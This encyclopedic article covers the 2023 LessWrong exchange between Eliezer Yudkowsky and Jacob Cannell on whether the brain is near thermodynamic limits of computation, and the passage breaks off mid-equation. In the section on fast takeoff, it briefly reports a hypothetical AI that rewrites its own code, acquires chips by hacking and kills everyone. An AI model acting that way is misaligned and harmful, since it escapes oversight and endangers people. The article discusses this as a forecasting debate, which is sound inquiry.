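# The 2023 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jacob Cannell on the efficiency of the brain

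## Yudkowsky's claim and Cannell's challenge

In April 2023 Jacob Cannell and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI), over how close the human brain comes to the physical limits of computing. Yudkowsky had written in 2021 that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows. Cannell thought this was badly wrong and that the brain is already about as efficient as a practical computer of its kind can be. The number mattered to both men because a very wasteful brain would leave AI a lot of room to surpass it. Cannell believed that Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden leap to superhuman AI required that room.

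Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and has argued for many years that superhuman AI would by default kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay against his views, calls him the central figure of the AI safety community. Cannell runs a market for renting graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI, and describes himself as a long-time student of neuroscience, deep learning and GPU programming. He also takes the danger from AI seriously, but during the exchange he put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5 to 10 percent, while he believed Yudkowsky's estimate was above 50 percent.

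### The Landauer limit

A computer that throws information away must give off heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the smallest possible amount in 1961. For each bit erased it is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. A memory cell that may hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics forbids the cell and its surroundings together from losing possible states, so the surroundings must gain some, and they gain them as heat. Bennett (1982) located the cost in the erasing alone: a machine can in principle take a measurement without producing any heat, and pays only when it wipes the record to make room for the next one.

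Ordinary computing constantly erases bits. For example, a machine that adds two eight-bit numbers and keeps only the sum erases about eight bits. Brains and today's chips both work this way, which engineers call irreversible computing. A reversible computer would avoid erasing bits and could in principle use less energy per step than the limit.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, kT is 4.28 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and multiplying by 0.693 gives 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Colder air outside the head makes no difference, because the brain must shed its heat through the skull and the blood, as the physicist Jess Riedel explained in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). A brain running on 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. It is much harder to say how many it needs for the thinking it does.

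### What a nerve impulse costs

A neuron at rest is like a charged battery. Most of the sodium ions are outside its membrane and most of the potassium ions are inside, and the interior is about 70 millivolts below the exterior. When an impulse arrives, channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in. The voltage at that spot reverses for about a millisecond, which opens the channels a little farther along and carries the impulse forward. Potassium then flows out and restores the resting voltage.

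All these ions flow from where they are plentiful to where they are scarce, turning the stored energy into heat. To restore the difference, a protein called the sodium-potassium pump pushes three sodium ions out of the cell and draws two potassium ions in for every molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, that it breaks down. According to Paras Chopra's explainer *Your brain runs on a light bulb*, this pump uses more ATP than anything else in a neuron. The brain as a whole uses only 5 percent more energy during demanding tasks than at rest, according to an estimate by Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues reported in Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025).

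At a synapse, where two neurons meet, the signal briefly becomes chemical. The impulse makes a few tiny sacs release neurotransmitter, whose molecules drift across the gap and open ion channels in the receiving cell. Cannell estimates in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that about ten ions pass through those channels for every neurotransmitter molecule, so the synapse amplifies the signal. The receiving cell must then pump its ions back, and the neurotransmitter must return to storage, both of which use more ATP.

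### Yudkowsky's passage

The half-million figure comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which Yudkowsky published in December 2021. He was answering a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, that tried to forecast human-level AI partly from how much computing brains do. The report gave even odds of "transformative AI" by 2052, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*. In the later *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Yudkowsky objected to the report's method, arguing that nobody knows how much computing an AI needs at a given level of knowledge about how to build one, and that biology cannot supply the answer.

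The energy claim is a side argument in that essay, which is mostly dialogues. In the first, set in 1988, a fictional Yudkowsky tells the roboticist Hans Moravec that a skilled builder could make a mind as able as a human's with fewer operations per second than a brain uses. He first argues that a typical neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second at most, so a brain must do in parallel what a chip could do in series. Serial steps can always imitate parallel ones, but the reverse often fails, so a brain must use more operations than necessary for some tasks.

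He then compares the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP. The enzyme may be close to 100 percent efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Brains have to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of axon and dendrite, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron and toward it, before that stretch can fire again. He estimates that a brain therefore uses roughly half a million times the energy that thermodynamics requires for its computing at body temperature, which makes it about two millionths as efficient as ATP synthase. Neurons are also far older than general intelligence. He argues that if evolution has done no better than this with neurons, the younger software running on them will not reach even 1 percent of the theoretical maximum.

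Yudkowsky did not show how he reached half a million, though other estimates are similar. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* reports Ralph Merkle's 1989 calculation that an impulse spends 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules on each jump between two nodes of Ranvier, the gaps in an axon's insulation. That is about 1.7 million times the Landauer limit, but the ratio measures waste only if a jump does no more than one bit's worth of computing. Yudkowsky's figure implies that a whole brain running on 20 watts could do all its useful work with about 10¹⁶ erasures a second, and he gives no argument for that count in the passage.

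The comparison with ATP synthase is weaker because it uses a different kind of efficiency. ATP synthase converts energy from one form to another, and its efficiency is the fraction of the input energy that ends up in the new form. The brain's efficiency here is the least heat its computation could release divided by the heat it does release. A cell could do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

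### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

*Brain Efficiency* appeared in January 2022, a month after Yudkowsky's essay. Cannell compares the brain with physical limits on several measures. He puts its energy efficiency within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. The brain is 10 to 100 times larger than it strictly has to be, partly because a smaller one would overheat. It is also about a million times slower than a digital chip, but Cannell considers this a worthwhile tradeoff because running slowly lets the brain keep an enormous memory in constant use on only ten watts.

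He later condensed the position into six points, which stand in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the announcement of a contest to test his claims:

1. Computers consist of smaller computers, down to elements a few nanometres across, about the size of molecules. Shrinking these any further is impossible in practice.
2. The Landauer limit sets the scale of the thermal noise at that size. Computing both fast and reliably takes several times the limit, or many times, for each bit.
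3. Interconnect, the wiring between elements, consists of similar elements that merely pass their input along. Wiring that avoids the energy loss does exist, with light signals for instance, but it is so bulky or slow that neither brains nor chips use it for this.
4. Fully reversible computers are possible in theory. They would pay heavily in size and speed, since they cannot discard intermediate results or clear errors as they go, and noise easily disturbs them.
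5. The brain is close to Pareto-efficient among practical ten-watt computers: a designer could hardly improve its energy use, speed or size without making another of them worse.
6. Chips are nearing the same frontier from another direction, and their shrinkage is almost over.

Cannell's list originally had only the first four points. He added points 5 and 6 after a commenter complained that none of the four mentioned the brain. The complaint had some merit, because only points 5 and 6 contradict Yudkowsky. Those two points depend on an estimate of how much computing a synapse does, as well as on the physics of small components.

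In April 2023, Cannell applied all this to the 2021 passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He rounded half a million up to six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) and called Yudkowsky "completely out of his depth" on three subjects.

Cannell first argued that the limit of kT ln 2 applies only to a switch that works infinitely slowly or gets the answer wrong half the time. A reliable switch, he said, needs closer to 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), about fifty times as much. He also objected that Yudkowsky had treated a synapse as a simple switch. According to Cannell, a synapse performs an analog multiply-accumulate, which means it multiplies the incoming signal by a stored weight and adds the result to a running sum. Third, he said Yudkowsky had left out the wiring, which loses energy along its whole length.

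Cannell's objection about synapses could account for the entire gap. *Brain Efficiency* puts the minimum for an eight-bit analog multiplication at about 100,000 charge carriers with roughly 0.1 electronvolt each. The total is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, a little over half a million times the Landauer limit for one bit. If Cannell is right about what a synapse does and how much energy that requires, Yudkowsky mistook necessary energy use for waste.

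### Why a fast takeoff would need an inefficient brain

Fast takeoff, or "foom", means an AI improving itself from about human level to far beyond it within days or weeks. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code to become more capable, repeats the process, and eventually builds nanotechnology and kills everyone. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell breaks this version into four assumptions, which are that the brain is poor hardware, the mind is clumsy software, nanotechnology offers vast room for better machines, and AI minds will be alien to ours.

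Such an AI has little time to acquire more chips. Cannell, who deals with the suppliers, thought that even a tenfold increase by renting or hacking was largely unrealistic. Most of the growth would have to come from getting more intelligence out of each dollar and each joule, which is possible only to the extent that existing machines fall short of the best possible ones. If brains are six orders of magnitude less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could keep improving by about that much after AI matched them. Cannell estimated that this would be two decades of progress at the usual pace, which self-improving AI might achieve much faster. If brains are already near the limit, an AI that matched their energy efficiency would already have made most of the possible improvements.

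He gave an example in the comments, in which one human brain's worth of AI takes ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and overpowering humanity takes ten billion brains' worth. The AI would then need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, while the world produces less than 5 terawatts by his figure. A millionfold gain in efficiency would cut the demand to 100 megawatts, a fraction of one power plant's output. The example depends heavily on the ten billion figure, which one commenter thought was at least 100,000 times too high. Dividing it by 100,000 reduces the demand to one gigawatt, about the output of one large power plant, before any gain in efficiency.

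An AI might also improve through better software. Cannell answers that evolution and AI engineers have arrived at much the same learning method, and that scale accounts for most of the rest. He expects some improvement in software but not many orders of magnitude, and he admitted that this argument was "softer and less quantitative" than the one about energy. His argument against the fourth assumption does not depend on thermodynamics. He points out that language models learn from human writing, and concludes that they take on human habits of thought.

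### The exchange in 2023

- 24 April: A user writing as DaemonicSigil posted *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, arguing that physics permits far more efficient machines than Cannell's figures suggest. Cannell replied that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers.
- 26 April: A reader whom Cannell's analysis had impressed, but who could not judge it, announced the $250 prize. Cannell offered to match the money.
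- 27 April: Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, rewrote part of his first post and answered DaemonicSigil.
- 24 July: The organiser named four winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*: DaemonicSigil, Steven Byrnes, a user called spxtr, and Ege Erdil, later a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Each received $150.

Yudkowsky's known replies are comments under the 26 April prize announcement, where he asked how an organ that pumps so many ions for each signal could be anywhere near the limit. None of the comments under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* appears to be his. Other readers argued with Cannell there, including Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

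## Whether pumping thousands of ions shows waste

In the comments under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Yudkowsky mainly argued that a synapse moves far too much matter per signal to be near a physical limit. By his count, one impulse at a synapse releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and sends thousands of ions through the membrane, and the cell must then put them all back. Each of these movements is irreversible, and he could not see how such a process could come within three orders of magnitude of maximum efficiency. He added that he had skimmed *Brain Efficiency* without checking its numbers and had found no answer there.

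Cannell replied that whether the pumping is wasteful depends on what a synapse does with an impulse. He compared a synapse to a connection in an artificial neural network. It must perform the multiply-accumulate, read its stored weight, adjust that weight as the brain learns, and amplify the signal so that noise does not obscure it farther down the dendrite. An analog device represents numbers by amounts of charge, and it needs many charge carriers to do so accurately.

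Yudkowsky answered that this did not explain the thousands of molecules and ions. Cannell agreed that a synapse would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude if it only combined two single bits, but said that it clearly does more. Yudkowsky objected a third time, saying this did not show why the more complicated work needed "the 10,000-fold redundancy". Another reader asked whether Cannell meant that each additional ion did roughly one bit of useful work. Cannell replied that a synapse needs storage for a weight, a way to decode the timing of impulses, a multiplier and a way to update the weight. He thought the stored weight needed about eight bits, because learning adds up many small and noisy corrections. He estimated that even the smallest conceivable digital circuit for all this would need 100,000 or more elements using 1 electronvolt each.

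Yudkowsky also quoted the statement in *Brain Efficiency* that an eight-bit analog multiplication takes about 100,000 carriers, and called it "utterly wack". Eight bits distinguish 256 levels. He asked whether this was really about the most efficient way to turn erased bits into thought. Cannell wrote that he was "not certain" of that, and that he considered synapses "reasonably efficient in a pareto tradeoff sense". This claim is weaker than the one in his 2022 post, which placed the brain within about a factor of ten of the fundamental energy limits for its size. A Pareto-efficient synapse can use far more energy than physics requires, as long as using less would make it slower or bulkier.

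Yudkowsky had thought that Cannell's calculations put today's GPUs close to the brain's efficiency, and therefore close to the limit of what is possible. He found this absurd because analog circuits can reportedly do the same multiplications with a hundredth of the energy. Cannell agreed with the hundredfold figure but denied that his calculations put GPUs that close. A GPU uses about 10⁻¹¹ joules to fetch one eight-bit weight from its memory, so fetching 10¹⁴ of them a second would take about a kilowatt, a hundred times the brain's power. The brain avoids this energy use by storing each weight where it is used. Yudkowsky replied that in that case he had "straightforwardly misunderstood that part".

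His mistake is understandable, because *Brain Efficiency* does put GPUs within one or two orders of magnitude of their limits. It uses this as indirect evidence about the brain, which matches their throughput on about a thirtieth of the power. But those limits apply to a device that performs all the same logical steps as the GPU. If an analog circuit can skip most of those steps, a GPU near its limits could still use much more energy than the multiplication needs.

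### The energy of one synaptic operation

Cannell estimates that the brain uses ten watts and performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second. Each operation would therefore use between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or roughly 3 million to 34 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

Measurements of metabolism give a similar answer. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) reports that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP a second. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* puts the energy from one molecule at about 20 kT, so the synapse runs on about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts. If an average synapse operates once every two seconds, as Cannell assumes, each operation uses 3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, well inside his range.

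The two men therefore roughly agreed on how much energy a synapse uses but disagreed on how much it needs. Yudkowsky claimed that each operation uses half a million times the necessary energy, which would make the necessary energy enough for about 7 to 70 bit erasures. A simple switch would need less, so his number does not depend on the crude picture of a synapse that Cannell attributed to him. The range even allows for an eight-bit multiplication. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil put the minimum for a digital one at 16 erasures, one for each bit of the two numbers multiplied.

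Cannell's minimum is roughly 80,000 to 800,000 times higher than Yudkowsky's. His 100,000 elements at 1 electronvolt each come to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, which is close to what the brain uses. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be 16 watts, more than he estimates for the whole brain, so he can't keep both that rate and 1 electronvolt per element. In his 2022 post, he assumes only 0.1 electronvolt per carrier, which brings the total down to between 0.16 and 1.6 watts.

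### Why the number of bits matters so much

Suppose a synapse represents a number by how many ions it lets through, and chance affects each ion separately. If about 100 get through, the count will typically vary by 10, an error of 10 percent. If about 10,000 get through, it will vary by 100, which is only 1 percent. The relative error falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of ions. To tell 2ᵇ levels apart, a synapse needs √N to be about 2ᵇ, so

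N ≈ 4ᵇ

where b is the precision in bits. Eight bits need about 65,000 ions, while five bits need about 1,000. Each added bit multiplies the number of ions, and the energy, by four.

Cannell reaches the same rule in *Brain Efficiency* by subtracting the randomness of the noise from the information that N perfect carriers could hold. With the usual approximation for the noise, this is

b ≈ log₂ N − ½ log₂ [2πe N α(1 − α)]

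where α is the chance that any one carrier goes wrong. He takes α to be at least 0.06 at the roughly 70 millivolts a brain uses. The factor 2πeα(1 − α) is then 0.96, so close to 1 that it drops out and leaves b ≈ ½ log₂ N. His 100,000 carriers work out to 8.3 bits.

This is the best answer to Yudkowsky's question about redundancy, though Cannell never put it to him so directly. The ions are redundant because a single one is unreliable. Ten thousand together convey about 6.6 bits, and no single ion has to encode anything. But this only explains why a machine that counts noisy particles needs so many. A digital machine can represent the same number with eight reliable elements. DaemonicSigil compared the two and got about 6,000 electronvolts for Cannell's analog multiplication and less than 0.32 electronvolts for a digital one.

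Cannell called that comparison nonsense, since a working digital multiplier contains thousands of switches and the wires between them. He has a point about multipliers that engineers know how to build. But his formula does not show that even an analog device must use 65,000 carriers. If the carriers made no errors, the noise term would vanish and about 256 would be enough for eight bits. At 1 electronvolt each, those 256 would use about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a fortieth of his 2022 minimum. He rules this out because he thinks such reliability, and the wiring for it, would take unrealistic amounts of energy, yet elsewhere he assigns a reliable switch an energy of 1 electronvolt.

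In *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), which Cannell cites for his noise formula, Sarpeshkar proposes that the most efficient computers mix analog and digital methods and spread information over many wires, each with only moderate precision. He thinks the brain probably works this way and owes much of its efficiency to it. This supports Cannell's high opinion of the brain's efficiency, but it makes a single eight-bit analog multiplier a doubtful standard for judging a synapse.

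### How precise synapses are

Cannell conceded in 2022 that eight bits might look arbitrary. He defended the choice with measurements averaging about five bits in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, and with experiments in which artificial networks needed five to eight bits per weight to learn well. He also noted that 100,000 carriers matches the number of ions that cross the receiving membrane in a typical transmission. At five bits, the formula gives a hundredth as many carriers, which no longer matches the ion count.

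Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) reported the five-bit measurements in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus about 6 micrometres across from electron microscope images. Most of the synapses there sit on spines, small knobs on a dendrite that are larger where the synapse is stronger. In a few places, one axon formed synapses on two spines of the same dendrite. The two synapses had received the same signals and belonged to the same cell, so any difference between them would show how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

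The 17 pairs they compared, some from other animals, were nearly identical. Volumes within a pair typically varied by about 8 percent, while the largest spines in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. With that variation, the range contains 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits. Later estimates are mostly lower. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* estimates 1.9 to 3.4 bits in various mammalian brains. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* uses a much larger map of mouse visual cortex, where synapse size looked like the sum of a two-valued part and a continuous part. Only the two-valued part matched when two synapses joined the same pair of cells. The continuous part may be largely random drift, in which case learning would set little more than one bit per synapse.

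| Precision | Noisy carriers needed | Energy at 0.1 electronvolt each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (Cannell's assumption) | 65,536 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules |
| 4.7 bits (Bartol and colleagues) | about 680 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules |
| 3.4 bits (top of the later range) | about 110 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| 1.9 bits (bottom of the later range) | about 14 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules |

A brain that spends 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ joules on an operation uses 10 to 100 times the minimum for eight-bit precision. At the measured precision of 4.7 bits, it uses about 1,000 to 10,000 times the minimum, even if Cannell is right that a synapse is an analog multiplier made of noisy carriers. His separate estimate that the brain's wiring uses up to about a watt does not depend on this comparison.

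All these figures describe the strength a synapse stores. A single transmission is much less precise. Synapses often fail to release any neurotransmitter when an impulse arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated that if half the impulses trigger a release, a synapse must average across 145 impulses to set its size as precisely as they observed. If one in ten does, it takes 1,306 impulses, or about 22 minutes at one impulse a second. Cannell may well be right that learning needs a precise weight, but the structure of the spine stores that weight, so the need for precision is no obvious reason for 100,000 ions to flow on every transmission.

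He also argued that most synapses have well below eight bits of precision, but that energy rises so steeply with precision that a minority of very precise ones could account for most of the average energy use. Bartol and colleagues found no such minority. The small spines in their sample matched their partners as closely as the large ones did.

In the comments, an engineer who works on AI chips had the opposite worry, that synapses with only four bits of precision would limit human judgement and let a more precise digital machine outperform a brain on the same power. Cannell answered that AI developers had moved from 32 bits to 16, were moving to 8 and would probably end up around 4. The reply is fair, but it weakens his estimate of the energy needed, since four bits need only 256 carriers.

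### Modelling a synapse and thinking with it

Another commenter granted that an eight-bit analog multiplication takes far more energy than erasing a bit, but argued that Cannell had confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation it performs. Simulating the particles of a gas might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but nobody would say that the gas itself performs that many. A chip rated at a million multiplications a second will multiply any million pairs of numbers its user supplies, whereas no one can use a brain's synapses that way. Engineers can also delete many connections from a trained network without much changing its behaviour, and the commenter expected that a brain could likewise lose many neurons. A brain might then be close to the limit for the exact thing it does but far from the limit for thinking.

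Cannell replied that one could say the same of a graduate student's first experiment on a GPU. The program may spend most of its time multiplying by zero, but everyone still rates the chip by the operations it can perform. His claim was about the brain's hardware, and he thought that how well a brain uses its 10¹⁵ synaptic operations was a question about software. The commenter answered that Cannell had not yet shown that human thought requires any of those operations, complained about his tone, and expected to stop arguing with him directly. Cannell said that the success of deep learning, together with slowing progress in chips, put the burden of proof on his critics. The commenter replied once more that human-level thought did not seem complicated enough to need much explaining.

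The gas analogy goes too far, because synapses change in ways that help an animal learn and gas particles do not. Cannell's distinction between hardware and software is also reasonable, but it greatly limits what thermodynamics can contribute to the argument about AI. Physics may determine how much energy each synaptic operation needs, but the energy needed for a thought also depends on how many operations it takes, which no law of physics determines. *Brain Efficiency* itself grants that the case against the brain is "quite strong" for tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

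Cannell's evidence about thinking in general comes mostly from vision. People recognise complex scenes in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps from one group of neurons to the next. He concludes that the brain's circuits use nearly the fewest possible steps. This is good evidence that the brain is fast for something made of such slow parts, but a circuit with very few steps may still use a great many neurons at each one. He acknowledges that the picture is "more complex" for circuit size.

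### Energy audits of the brain

*Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* attributes about 80 percent of the brain's energy use to synapses. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports a budget for rodent grey matter that excludes basic cell maintenance and assigns 50 percent to the effects of signals on receiving cells and 20 percent to impulses. One impulse uses about 120 million ATP molecules, or 10⁻¹¹ joules at 20 kT per molecule, but that impulse may serve thousands of synapses.

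According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a neuron admits only 25 percent more sodium during an impulse than the theoretical minimum needed to change its membrane's voltage, and older energy budgets overestimated how much energy impulses use. This shows that neurons waste few ions in producing an impulse, but not that a signal has to take the form of an impulse.

Synapses also appear to save energy at the expense of information. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapse that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. Larger currents there would have conveyed more information, but the natural size of the current conveyed the most information per unit of energy. Cannell's weaker claim predicts this kind of tradeoff, at least among the currents that this type of synapse can produce.

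The physicist Jess Riedel's view, given in his 2020 conversations with Open Philanthropy, was closer to Yudkowsky's. He thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit, because most of the brain's heat comes from cell maintenance and other processes unrelated to computing. Even a nerve signal that makes a leg kick uses far more energy than its few bits require. Riedel suspected that such a complicated system needs redundancy to work at all. He added that engineers have not come close to the limit with useful computers either, and he saw no reason to assume that evolution had solved such a hard problem.

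Comparisons of the whole brain with the physical limit have produced very different results. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998 percent of the energy use they analysed to communication, and predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation uses close to the minimum energy per bit that physics allows. In a new audit published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021, Levy and Calvert found that a neuron's computational efficiency falls short of the physical optimum by a factor of about 10⁸, which is 200 times the gap Yudkowsky claimed. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), however, concludes from the shapes of reconstructed neurons and the ions they move that the cortex computes at the Landauer limit.

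These works differ mainly in what they count as a computation. In the 2020 paper, it can be an event as small as a single proton tunnelling inside an ion channel, and a brain has enough of those events to account for nearly all its heat. According to a more recent theory, reported in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*, the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer limit and performs up to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, thousands of times Cannell's estimate. Even at that rate, a brain running on 20 watts would use about 1,100 times the limit on each operation. For the ratio of 1.26 to hold, every operation would have to erase some 850 bits.

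## Which physical limit the brain should be measured against

All these comparisons use the Landauer limit, which Cannell considered too low to be a realistic minimum energy for any working computer. DaemonicSigil, Steven Byrnes and spxtr each disputed part of his reasoning, mostly in comments under the prize announcement. Byrnes has a doctorate in physics, and spxtr is a physicist who works on nanoelectronics.

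### The energy of a reliable bit

Landauer pictured a stored bit as a particle in one of two wells separated by an energy barrier. Heat jostles the particle, and the chance that it crosses a barrier of height E falls as e^(−E/kT). By Cannell's figures, a bit is wrong 49 percent of the time at 0.02 electronvolts and 1 percent of the time at 0.1 electronvolts. At the 1 electronvolt he considers necessary, the chance of error is about 10⁻¹⁷.

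A high wall between the wells protects the bit but means that erasing it takes more energy. To reset the bit to 0, the machine lifts the well that stands for 1 until the particle spills into the 0 well. The particle rises almost to the top of the wall, then falls and turns all that energy into heat. If it was already in the 0 well, the lift takes no energy. In *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit* (2023), DaemonicSigil simulated this method with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ and found that erasing a bit took about 20 kT on average, or half an electronvolt.

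DaemonicSigil then found a method that uses less energy. The wall has to be high only while the computer still needs the bit, so the machine can lower it before erasing. The model has four positions in a row. The particle sits at one end or the other, and the two middle positions have high energy and form the wall. The machine lowers the energy of the middle positions and raises that of the outer ones, so the particle moves inward. Nothing now separates the two middle positions, and the particle wanders between them until its position no longer depends on where it started. The machine then slowly raises the energy of one middle position, and the particle drifts into the other.

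That last step is cheap because raising an empty position costs nothing. Raising a position by a small amount dE costs p dE on average, where p is the chance that the particle is there. If the machine goes slowly enough for the particle to settle at every height, then p = 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)), and the total is

∫₀^∞ dE / (1 + e^(E/kT)) = kT ln 2

Almost all of this energy is used during the first few kT of the increase, while the particle may still be in the position. Continuing to 35 kT reduces the chance of error to 10⁻¹⁵ and uses almost no additional energy. The whole procedure used 0.81 kT in the simulation, 17 percent above the Landauer limit. It took about 1,200 times as long as the particle's typical thermal jump, compared with 139 times for erasing a bit that started without a wall.

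Cannell replied that DaemonicSigil had confused the average energy needed for many erasures with the energy needed to erase one particular bit reliably. This is a misreading, because only the energy is an average, and each erasure has just a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of failing. He also argued that moving a wall amounts to moving another bit, which the machine must keep track of or use energy to erase. DaemonicSigil answered that the walls move in exactly the same way whatever the bit was, so their motion holds no information. If it did, Landauer's own method would have the same problem.

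Cannell's best evidence was a statement by Mike Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing, that any reliable irreversible device must lose about 1 electronvolt per operation, "full stop, end of story". Frank later commented on the post that he had meant conventional designs, which discard the signal's energy. More complicated methods can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but they are slower, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls. Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, reported the first measurement of the heat from erasing a single bit, which used a tiny bead in two wells made by a laser. The laser certainly used far more energy than the bit did, and this is the kind of energy use Frank had in mind.

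DaemonicSigil was therefore right about the physics, while Cannell's figure is reasonable for the computers that people build. The slower method might suit a brain, because an impulse lasts about a millisecond, which is long enough for 1,200 thermal jumps if each takes less than 0.8 microseconds. But the dispute could not have settled the larger question, because even if Cannell had been right, his factor of fifty would have cut Yudkowsky's figure of half a million only to about 10,000.

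### Reversible computing

DaemonicSigil's earlier post, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, looked beyond the machines people build today. A machine can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit before erasing it. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell had dismissed superconducting wires as impractical, but some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. DaemonicSigil wrote that perhaps nobody will ever build a better computer than the brain, but that the obstacle would then be engineering, and it is misleading to cite thermodynamics.

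Cannell replied that he had only meant conventional, irreversible computers, and that a reversible one could obviously beat the brain on energy someday. He doubted that it would be practical, mainly because of noise. He cited a proof by Siamak Taati that reversible cellular automata, grids of simple cells that update by a fixed rule, quickly lose their contents when there is noise. Correcting the errors requires erasing bits, which again uses energy. Cannell expected reversible computers to be larger than a brain and to work well only in very cold, quiet places, such as the dark side of the Moon. He described the field as little more than Frank and some graduate students. Frank, in his own comment, called reversible computing more promising than reducing the energy used to erase bits, but agreed that nobody has yet shown it to be practical.

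One commenter complained that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" sounds far more impressive than "near the limit unless someone makes reversible computing work". Cannell called this fair and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". He said he nearly always meant this but had perhaps sometimes forgotten to specify it.

He insisted, though, that Yudkowsky had been talking about conventional machines too. He saw no reason for Yudkowsky to mention ion pumping if he was comparing the brain with a machine whose wiring loses no energy. He concluded that Yudkowsky either was wrong about conventional computers or agreed that the brain was near their limit and was thinking of exotic ones.

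On a third reading, the limit is kT ln 2 for each bit erased, which is the most natural meaning of Yudkowsky's phrase "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature". A machine at that limit would erase bits, as a brain does, but with perfect efficiency. Nobody knows how to build one, and Cannell's practical limits are well above kT ln 2, so he could be right about every buildable computer without refuting Yudkowsky's number. He has a stronger case against Yudkowsky's use of the number as a sign that evolution designs badly, because the brain's failure to match a machine that engineers can't build either is weak evidence of bad design.

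Cannell also argued that such a large improvement would require reversible computing. If a brain used a millionth of its ten watts to perform 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, each operation would have 10⁻²⁰ joules, enough to erase about three bits. This argument is correct for his higher estimate of the brain's speed, but at his lower estimate, Yudkowsky's actual figure leaves enough energy for an eight-bit multiplication without reversible computing.

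### Sending a bit along a wire

Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long. At each step, every tile erases its bit and copies its neighbour's. He takes the length of a tile from the quantum wavelength of an electron, 1.23 nanometres at 1 volt, and puts the energy per tile at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 0.6 electronvolts. A millimetre of wire has about 800,000 tiles, so sending one bit that far takes 81 femtojoules (81 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules).

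He supported this by imagining a wire cut in half. The first half must deliver a reliable bit to the second, just as the whole wire must deliver one to the device at its end. The same applies to each quarter, and so on down to the shortest possible piece. Pieces that passed a bit along without erasing anything would use less energy, but noise would build up from one piece to the next.

Byrnes rejected this model entirely. A metal wire conducts, so it evens out any difference in voltage along its length. On a chip, the voltage at one end of a wire takes much longer to rise than a signal takes to cross the wire, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Neighbouring pieces therefore never hold different bits, and nothing has to be erased to make them match.

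He gave an example in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. A thin wire runs through the middle of a hollow conductor ten times as wide, with a vacuum between them. To send a 1, the sender raises the wire from zero to 10 millivolts, which takes

E = ½CV² = πε₀V²L / ln 10

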